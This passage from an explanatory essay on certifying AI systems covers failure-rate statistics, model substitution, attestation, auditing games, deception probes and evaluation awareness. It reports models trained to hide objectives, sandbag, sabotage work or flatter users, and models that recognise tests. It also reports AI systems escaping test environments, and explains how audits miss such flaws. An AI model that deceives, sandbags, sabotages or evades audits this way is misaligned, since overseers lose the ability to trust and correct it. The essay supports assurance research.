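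Failures also have to be recognised as failures. An assessor who overlooks a fifth of them can claim a ceiling of only 0.125% after 3,000 apparently clean cases. False alarms cause more trouble. Expert labels are expensive, so assessors often ask another language model to judge the answers, and Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out what a certificate can rest on in that case. If the judge flags a share T of the real failures and a share F of the correct answers, then

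share of answers flagged = F + (T − F) × failure rate.

Suppose the judge flags 80% of real failures and 5% of correct answers. It would then flag 5% of answers from a perfect adviser and 5.75% from an adviser that fails on 1% of patients. To tell the two apart, the assessor must know the judge's false-alarm rate to well within 0.75 percentage points. Checking the judge against 500 answers that experts have labelled correct gives an estimate of that rate with a standard error of about 1 point, and having the judge assess more cases does not reduce this error.

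Feng and colleagues propose a test whose pass mark accounts for this uncertainty, which keeps the risk of false certification at the chosen level. If the judge is accurate enough, the test can pass more good systems than one that uses human labels alone. But their example tolerates a failure rate of 25%, and the statistical requirements are much harder to meet at the rates that triage needs.

Some alignment methods include a statistical guarantee, for example that a model will violate a stated constraint with at most a given probability. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, analyses a broad family of these methods. The guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, and they can fail when developers use *proxy data* in training, such as the scores of a learned evaluator, in place of human judgements. The proxies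 can make the data statistically dependent in ways that the guarantee doesn't allow for, so a system can appear certified and still violate its constraints. For example, if one evaluator both trained the adviser and graded its test, its mistakes about chest pain could end up in the adviser and go unnoticed in the test. The paper also derives conditions under which valid certification is possible again, so an assessor can ask the developer to show that these conditions hold.

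### Repeated attempts

The 5% in the zero-failure bound is the chance that an adviser exactly at the 0.1% limit passes by luck. If its vendor can try again with fresh cases each time, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, in five attempts and about 40% in ten.

Retrying the test mainly helps vendors whose advisers are slightly too unreliable. A clearly bad adviser, with a failure rate of 0.2%, has only a 0.25% chance of passing each time, and about a 1.2% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

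The calculation also assumes that every attempt uses new cases. If the vendor learns which notes the adviser got wrong, fixes those errors and retakes the same test, the adviser can pass without having improved on any other patient. *ProxyGuard* (2026), which is about releasing synthetic and altered datasets, gives the rule that data used for tuning cannot also justify the final claim. An assessor who returns detailed feedback therefore has to stop using those cases.

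An assessor who knows about retries can easily correct for them. To keep the total risk at 5% over five attempts, each attempt has to meet a standard of about 1%, which takes 4,600 clean cases instead of 3,000. The vendor's private rehearsals are harder to count, and so are attempts with other assessors, especially if the vendor is looking for a lenient one. A certificate that reports "no failures in 3,000 cases" should therefore also give the number of attempts.

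### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to learn about rare failures without running millions of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model may have a small probability of answering a request harmfully even if it refused that request when tested. They measure this probability for each test request, transform the ten highest values so that they should lie close to a straight line, and extend the line to the number of requests expected in use. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record.

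Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000 requests. For misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful to a developer who wants to know which problem to work on first, but it would be too rough for triage. If a forecast of 50 failures a year is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true number could be anywhere from 5 to 500. The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution.

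Other methods make failures more common and then correct for it. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample its answers. A harmful answer that the altered model is 2,000 times more likely to give than the original counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain testing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and devote more of the sampling budget to half-finished answers whose internal signals suggest that they will go wrong. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a vendor may not grant.

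Kim and colleagues instead change the inputs, concentrating on those that tend to cause failures. This cut the number of tests by a factor of 156 in the best case, but by a factor of less than four in another. The method learns where to look from the failures it has already found, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study. It would have nothing to learn from if an adviser had no failures in 3,000 cases. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for generating examples of rare behaviours, points to the same difficulty. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples until it has enough real examples and then trains the model on them.

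If a failure comes in degrees, testers can estimate the probability of a rare, extreme case in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied answers that run on far too long. Suppose 10% of prompts lead to answers of over 1,000 words, 10% of those to over 2,000, and 10% of those to over 4,000. Multiplying the three gives a probability of one in 1,000 for the longest answers, although no step involved an event rarer than one in ten. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations, even for commercial models such as GPT-5.4 that they could only query from outside. It's less clear what the stages would be for a triage category, which is either right or wrong by a step or two. The study's prompts were also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

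OpenAI has come closest to testing models under realistic conditions before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies, then compared those rates with the rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

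Predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, only 11 of the 20 categories had forecasts that beat a simple guess of no change. The simulation did worst on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The researchers note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

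A hospital could do something similar by running last year's notes through the adviser it plans to use next month. I expect this to be more informative than 3,000 invented cases, but the rule of three still limits what it can show, because a department that produces 50,000 notes a year has only 50,000 to replay.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

The calculator-hacking forecast went wrong mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of real use. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from ChatGPT's. They estimate that if the conditions had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. So an assessor who tests the right model with the wrong software around it can be badly mistaken about how it will behave. Besides the model, the triage adviser has a *system prompt* (the vendor's standing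 instructions), perhaps a tool for looking up drug interactions, and settings for how randomly it chooses words. Any of these can change while the model stays the same.

Behaviour also drifts while a release is in use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes between releases were bigger than the largest weekly changes. They can't say how much of the weekly variation came from the model's users and how much from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt. This hardly matters to a hospital, because either could make an old test result misleading.

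The model can also change without notice. Many vendors don't run their own models but send requests to a provider through an *API*, an online interface that returns only text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider might secretly use a cheaper model, or a *quantised* copy (which stores the weights less precisely to save memory), to save money or keep the service running when demand is high. If a provider did this for 10% of requests, 5,000 of the hospital's 50,000 recommendations each year would come from an uncertified model.

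Cai and colleagues found it hard to detect from text alone whether a provider had substituted another model. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of its quantised copy were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because it can usually give only its family name, and a system prompt can make it give another. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

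*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, gets better results if the auditor has a copy of the genuine model. The auditor calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The method corrects for differences in settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, and then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. In 13 of the 16 set-ups tested, with 200 requests at a total cost of less than 16 cents, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that a provider had substituted another model for 10% of requests. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 7% of the time.

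In the other three set-ups, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one of them the method never detected it. A hospital should worry most about this kind of substitution because it resembles an ordinary version change. The hospital also couldn't use the method if the model's weights were secret.

There seems to be no published figure for how often providers substitute models, and neither study measured it. The closest figure comes from *API-TAIL*, which found that ten of 36 services offering one of two open models used heavily compressed weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the user's setting for randomness. Some disclose this, so the count isn't evidence of fraud. Still, a test of the model on another service would not have tested the systems those ten were running.

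### Tying a test result to a model

Cryptographic methods can show that the model in use is the one that was tested. The simplest is a *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The assessor calculates the hash of the adviser's weights, prompt and program code and prints it on the certificate. If the hospital runs the adviser on its own computers, it can repeat the calculation in minutes at almost no cost. If a provider runs it elsewhere, the hospital has to trust the provider, which could send the correct hash while running a different model.

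A *trusted execution environment* addresses this with special hardware. It is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into or alter, and it has a chip that signs statements about which software is running inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The sealed environment starts up, and its chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded. The vendor and the assessor both check the signature.
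2. The vendor sends in the encrypted model and the assessor sends in the encrypted test. Neither can see what the other sent, so the vendor keeps its weights secret and can't train on the test questions.
3. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record that contains the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score.
4. When the hospital uses the adviser, a new sealed environment loads the model and compares its hash with the published record. If they differ, it stops. If they match, each recommendation comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it.

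The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors at fewer than 2 word fragments per second, compared with about 200 on a graphics processor. At that speed, a recommendation of 100 fragments would take almost a minute, too long at a triage desk. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but judging from their price table, this figure seems to leave out the sealed environment, and the full cost seems to be about 48 times that of a graphics processor. They expect that graphics processors with built-in support could reduce the overhead to about fivefold, but they haven't tested this.

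The hospital would also have to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such environments. It would also need to check in the signed record which version of the model was tested. The design lets a vendor test a compressed version and then deploy the full one, on the assumption that the compressed version is a good approximation, so the hospital could be relying on a test of a slightly different model.

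A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else (*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, 2025). Here, the statement would be "the model with this hash gave this answer to this input". *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for a whole test. The vendor translates the model into simple arithmetic steps, and a program uses these to generate one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The vendor then runs the test and makes a proof for each answer. Anyone with the checking key can confirm that the model gave those answers and work out its score, while the weights stay secret.

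The method is not yet practical for large models because making the proofs takes too much computing. A language model needs a separate proof for every word fragment it writes, and South and colleagues demonstrated the method only on small models. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, which is also slow.

South and colleagues suggest that a provider could answer immediately and supply the proof later, or prove only the answers that a customer challenges. Random challenges would work well against a provider that substitutes another model for some of its answers, and the rule of three gives the number of challenges needed. If a provider uses another model for 10% of patients, 30 random challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one of those patients. The provider must not know in advance which answers the hospital will challenge.

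All of these methods connect a score to a model, but a signed score from a weak test is still weak evidence. If the 3,000 cases were all sprained ankles, or the answer key was wrong about strokes, the proof would still be valid. The methods also cover only what went into the hash. A drug database on another company's server can change overnight without changing the hash. The methods don't prevent retries either, since a vendor can alter one weight, get a new hash and present the adviser as an untested model. An assessor can make this harder by publishing every result, including the failures, under the vendor's name as well as the model's hash.

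### Expiry and re-testing

Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the version tested, so every change should end the certificate. That would be impractical if the vendor only corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt, and unaffordable if each new certificate takes 3,000 expert-labelled cases. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing different parts on different schedules. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as company governance, periodically, review the system after a major event such as a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that can change daily, such as the behaviour of an API.

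For the triage adviser, the certificate could list the changes that end it immediately, such as a new model, a new edition of the triage policy or an extension to children. After smaller changes, the vendor could rerun the old test cases and report any answer that changed. This takes little work and is a good way to catch unintended changes. But the vendor knows those cases by now, so the assessor needs fresh ones to support a new upper limit on the failure rate, even if no answers changed.

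A fixed expiry date is still useful for changes that nobody noticed, such as a shift in the kind of patients who come to the hospital. How long a certificate should last depends on how quickly things change, and there is no formula for that. If re-tests are frequent, the assessor should avoid the zero-failure rule. The good adviser that fails once in 10,000 cases would pass five such tests in a row only 22% of the time, so the hospital would probably lose a reliable tool.

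Monitoring the system in use can also be slow to detect a rise in failures. The department sees about 1,000 patients a week, so if the failure rate tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%, there would be about three errors a week instead of one. It could take a month or more to be confident that the increase wasn't chance. That assumes someone notices the errors promptly, but it may take weeks if a patient went home with the wrong category.

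Hospitals can learn faster by pooling their records. Twenty departments of this size would see a million patients a year, so after three years without a failure they could support the ceiling of one in a million that no assessor could afford to test for. They would all have to use the same version throughout. If the vendor released a new one every month, each version would be used on about 83,000 patients, and the lowest ceiling they could support before the next update would be about one in 28,000.

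## Experiments with deliberately misaligned models

When an assessor finds nothing wrong with the triage adviser, the adviser may be sound or the assessor may have missed a flaw. Researchers measure how often assessors miss flaws by running *auditing games*, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Airports can test their security staff similarly, by sending a fake bomb through the scanner in a suitcase. Researchers call the flawed models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

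A game can measure two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of flawed models that the assessor passes. If a certificate depended on the assessor's verdict, every miss would be a false certification. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound models that the assessor rejects. Some games include no sound models, so they can't measure false alarms.

### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the errors of *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often. A triage adviser with a similar flaw would propose whatever category its automated grader tended to score highly. The researchers also trained the model to keep its objective secret.

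*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four teams investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found its objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but with only one team in the restricted group, skill or luck could also explain the difference. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

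People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes AI agents that can take a human team's place and start afresh each time. An agent with tools for chatting, searching the training data and reading the model's internals found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often stuck with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used this game to develop the agents, so both figures may overstate the agents' ability.

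Anthropic built two other agents for narrower jobs. One held hundreds of probing conversations that revealed 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read the transcripts it selected. The other wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of the failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. An assessor who suspects a specific behaviour therefore has a much easier job than one who doesn't know what to look for.

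### Detection rates by flaw and by tool

*AuditBench* is the largest set of such models so far. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours with either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. The auditor, an agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

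Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Both figures are generous because the agent could make ten guesses per attempt and every model had a behaviour to find.

Detection depended heavily on the behaviour:

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with an added tool |
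|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 attempts | 37 of 64, with reports from an automated tester |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with the same reports |
| Argues against specific AI regulations | 1 of 16 (one version of the model) | 15 of 16, with the best tool |

The second behaviour would be a serious flaw in a triage adviser, since a tired nurse who underestimates how ill a patient is needs an adviser that disagrees. Agents using chat alone found it about a quarter of the time. The first row shows that more evidence can also make an auditor worse. Agents with the automated reports relied on them too much and explored less on their own. In another case, the reports correctly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

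How a flaw was trained into a model mattered as much as which flaw it was. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, and there no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training.

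In the hidden-objective game, by contrast, Anthropic found that internal tools and a search of the training data were key to its agents' success. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the games used different models and different training, and *AuditBench* did not offer its agent the training data. Neither result supports ranking internal evidence above external evidence in general.

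Some flaws are nearly impossible to find from outside without specific information about them. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician in narrow circumstances, and to act like ordinary assistants otherwise. In those circumstances, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time. An auditor who knew that a secret loyalty might exist never found it with five standard techniques, even when the auditor also knew the circumstances. Once the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the techniques succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts. Examining the training data worked better. A language model that rated samples of the data for concern could pick out the planted examples even when they made up about 3% of it, though less precisely than at higher shares. A vendor that keeps its training data secret therefore withholds some of the most useful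 evidence.

### False alarms

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a game about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do. Sandbagging matters for any certificate that rests on a model being incapable of some harm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a blue team of three or four people received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were sound models with ordinary abilities, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

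After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, questioning the models and examining their internals, the team had classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but suspected all three sound models, and its report called the other sandbagger "the only model that should be deployed". With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one sound model, but it lost confidence in its correct suspicion of the first sandbagger. It ended with two correct classifications out of five, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin flips.

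The same study found that training a sandbagging model on one correct worked example of a task was enough to restore its full performance on that task. The training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so it was not a reliable way to tell which models had been sandbagging. But an assessor who only wants to know what a model can do could train it first and then measure it, without determining whether it had been sandbagging.

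An easier test had a better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data, but had not been trained to hide this from an auditor. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly.

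The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but the averages obscured it because they included thousands of other conversations, many with milder misbehaviour. A certificate that reports only an average alignment score could hide sabotage in the same way.

Both games were small. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, an assessor who catches three saboteurs out of three could still have a miss rate of up to 63%, because an assessor with that miss rate would catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Taylor and colleagues state that ten models, counting a trial round, and a single blue team cannot give a detection rate with any statistical guarantee.

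### The identical-record argument

All the assessors in these games faced flaws that left some trace. If the adviser had a hidden objective but behaved impeccably in every test, its test record would be identical to that of an adviser without one. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of a hidden objective, although many laws presume that somebody can verify this.

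Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. After an assessor passes a model,

new odds of a hidden objective = old odds × miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate).

As a made-up example, suppose that one in ten models of some type has a hidden objective and that the assessor raises no false alarms. If the assessor misses 42% of hidden objectives, as *AuditBench*'s agent did with its best tool, a pass lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. With a miss rate of 78%, the average for the hardest *AuditBench* models, the probability falls only to 8%. If concealment is perfect, the miss rate is 100% and the probability stays at 10%, however many tests the assessor runs.

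A pass can even be evidence against a model. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the team suspected every sound model, so the only model it passed was a sandbagger. Five models are far too few to establish a pattern, but the result shows why a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

The argument is valid, but it assumes perfect concealment, and most of the planted flaws in these games showed up in somebody's tests. A clean record can therefore be evidence against a hidden objective, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the model could have concealed one, which the assessor doesn't know. Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to claims of absence. They accept that tests can support claims about bias or about what a model can do, so their argument doesn't undermine the behaviour version of the hospital's certificate.

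Regulators already approve aircraft and medical devices on probabilistic evidence. Seth and Sankarapu reply that these cases differ because engineers understand how those products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions they meet. Unlike an aircraft wing, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

They want assessors to examine three kinds of internal evidence together: signals in the model's activations, the effect of disabling particular components, and how safety training changed the model. They admit that internal evidence could prove as fragile as behavioural evidence, and consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would also change their minds if assessors began to routinely catch hidden objectives from behaviour alone.

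A flawed model's answers may look identical to a sound model's and still differ statistically. In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained students on the answers that 14 *AuditBench* models gave to everyday requests. When asked directly about hidden behaviour, the teachers disclosed it in 22% of answers on average, and the students in 65% at their peak. Removing from the training data every answer that visibly showed the planted behaviour made no significant difference.

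The method also produced some false confessions. When the teacher had no planted behaviour, the student's answers matched 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time, but matched the other two 16.5% of the time. This is because models pressed to name a goal tend to invent one about pleasing users or promoting their maker. The gains were much smaller when the student came from a different base model, or when the teacher had the stronger training against confessing. An outside assessor would therefore need the developer to supply an early version of the model to use as the student.

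### Probes for deception

A *probe* is the simplest kind of internal evidence. While a model writes an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers collect activations from honest and deceptive answers and fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for deception and low for honesty. The probe then flags any answer whose sum is above a chosen threshold.

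Papers usually report a probe's quality as *AUROC*, the probability that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study whose probes scored 0.96 to 0.999 on realistic cases of concealment and caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones.

Even at that level, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose the adviser makes 50,000 recommendations a year, of which 50 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of these with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 48 deceptive recommendations and 500 honest ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. This is acceptable if someone has time to check ten or eleven alarms a week, but a single alarm would be very weak grounds for refusing a certificate.

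Other probes do much worse at the same false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% with false alarms on 1%. Seth and Sankarapu propose that assessors require an AUROC of at least 0.95. This probe would meet that requirement, even though it missed about four in five deceptive cases at the 1% false-alarm rate. A standard for probes should therefore set a minimum detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

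The *AgentDecept* probe had no access to the activations of Google's Gemini, the model behind the deceptive agents. The researchers instead replayed the agents' records through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations. The probe still worked to some extent, which is encouraging for assessors who cannot inspect a commercial model's internals. But it measures signs of deception in the text, as GLM-4.7-Flash processes it, rather than anything in Gemini itself.

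Probes often fail on material unlike their training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became very unreliable when the subject or style of the text changed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that deception comes in several kinds that need different probes. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over an earlier probe, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. But that choice depended on knowing the results, and an assessor looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know which kind to expect.

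The sandbagging game is an example of this under time pressure. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the results. The rules also barred the red team from training its models against such probes. A real developer might do that, even by accident, if it used the assessor's probe to decide which version to release.

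A probe may also stop working when the model is updated. Each weight in the probe applies to a particular number inside the model, and retraining can change what that number represents. An assessor would have to validate the probe again on examples of deception from the new version, which somebody would first have to produce.

### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It would help a model with a hidden objective to behave well during tests, but it can also distort the results of a model that hides nothing. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse: recognising a test, mentioning this in written reasoning, and acting on it. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting on it.

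Most published rates of test awareness count only the cases where a model mentions being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports such rates for 15 models, 11 of which stayed below 5% in every condition. The average was 2.7% when the user supplied a cue about the preferred answer and 0.9% when a software tool supplied it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found extremely low rates, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it.

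Evidence from inside the models supports that warning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, tested in early 2026, considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of conversations in the main set of behavioural tests, as suggested by an analysis of its activations. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates for its successor, Claude Mythos 5, as significant and "not always verbalized". A drop in how often a model mentions being tested therefore doesn't prove that it is less aware of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned them less often than the previous version, but Anthropic found that it could still often tell tests from real use, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

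How much test recognition distorts a result depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test conversations, recognises 29% of them as tests, and never misbehaves in the ones it recognises. Its rate in the others is 1% ÷ 0.71, or about 1.4%, and the assessor can use that figure if the two groups are otherwise similar. But test-writers often put the strongest incentives to misbehave in the most contrived scenarios. If the recognised 29% included every scenario that would otherwise have led the model to misbehave, the assessor might see no misbehaviour and so have no rate to adjust.

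Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. When Anthropic altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of tests, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Other studies link mentions of a test in a model's written reasoning with more refusals and better safety scores. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such mentions had at most small effects on the answers of several open models. That experiment changed the written reasoning, and the models may still have recognised the test without mentioning it.

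Measurements from activations can also mislead, because a probe for "this is a test" may be reacting only to the layout of test prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends combining several measures. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Replaying the hospital's old notes should also arouse less suspicion than using invented emergencies, and an assessor can check this by measuring evaluation awareness on both.

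### How far the detection rates carry over

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them with a little extra training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, while a flaw that arose over months of ordinary training could be more widespread. Sheshadri and colleagues name this as a limitation of *AuditBench*. Auditors in these games also know that someone may have planted a flaw, so they may search harder than an assessor with a hundred routine certificates to issue.

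The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. Taylor and colleagues think sandbagging that arises by accident could be easier to catch, because the model might reveal the sandbagging in its reasoning. They add that it could also be harder to catch if the model adapted to the assessor's methods.

The most worrying case is a model that reliably evades audits through its own strategic reasoning. According to Prasanna and colleagues, no existing model organism does this, so researchers study parts of the problem separately, such as a planted aim or a trained reluctance to confess. Auditors will also improve, and an agent built on a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better on the same 56 models. Because both models and auditors are changing, a detection rate from 2025 or early 2026 is a poor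 estimate for a system assessed today.

An assessor could instead measure its own error rates on the product being certified. The vendor would supply copies of the triage adviser, an independent team would plant different flaws in some of them, and the assessor would sort the flawed copies from the untouched ones without help. If the assessor caught all of 30 flawed copies, the rule of three would put its miss rate at no more than about 10%. Correctly passing all of another 30 untouched copies would put the same limit on its false alarm rate. Those figures would hold for flaws like the planted ones, so the certificate should list the kinds of flaws the team planted.

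## Records of real assessments of alignment claims

In an auditing game, the red team knows which models have a flaw, so it can check the assessor's answers. Nobody has the correct answers for a commercial system, so outsiders have to judge a real assessment by what the assessor could examine and how the system behaves later. The events of 2026 allow outsiders to compare the two. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.

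### Assessments before the incidents

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* lists the problems they looked for, including flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse. Each company used its own tests, and both relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the testing. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models followed the order of priority among instructions but did less well against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The Claude 4 models did especially well on some tests for scheming and especially badly on others.

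A competitor has little reason to be lenient, so its assessment is better evidence than a self-assessment. But the models were already public, so no release depended on the results. Each company also said its newest model, which the other had not tested, was better.

Outsiders can also check a developer's argument instead of running their own tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which assesses whether the company's model might work against it. OpenAI arranged a similar review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors examined the method and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI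 also published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. The review concerned the model's abilities rather than its alignment, but the record of what the outsiders changed is unusually clear.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, though some decline payment. It also has them sign non-disclosure agreements and approves their publications in advance. METR takes no payment from AI companies. But according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it depends on them for access to unreleased models and for free computing, and admits that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

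METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the evaluation. OpenAI had provided the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR measured how long a software task the model could complete, and warned that the result depended heavily on how it chose to handle the data.

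### The Hugging Face attack

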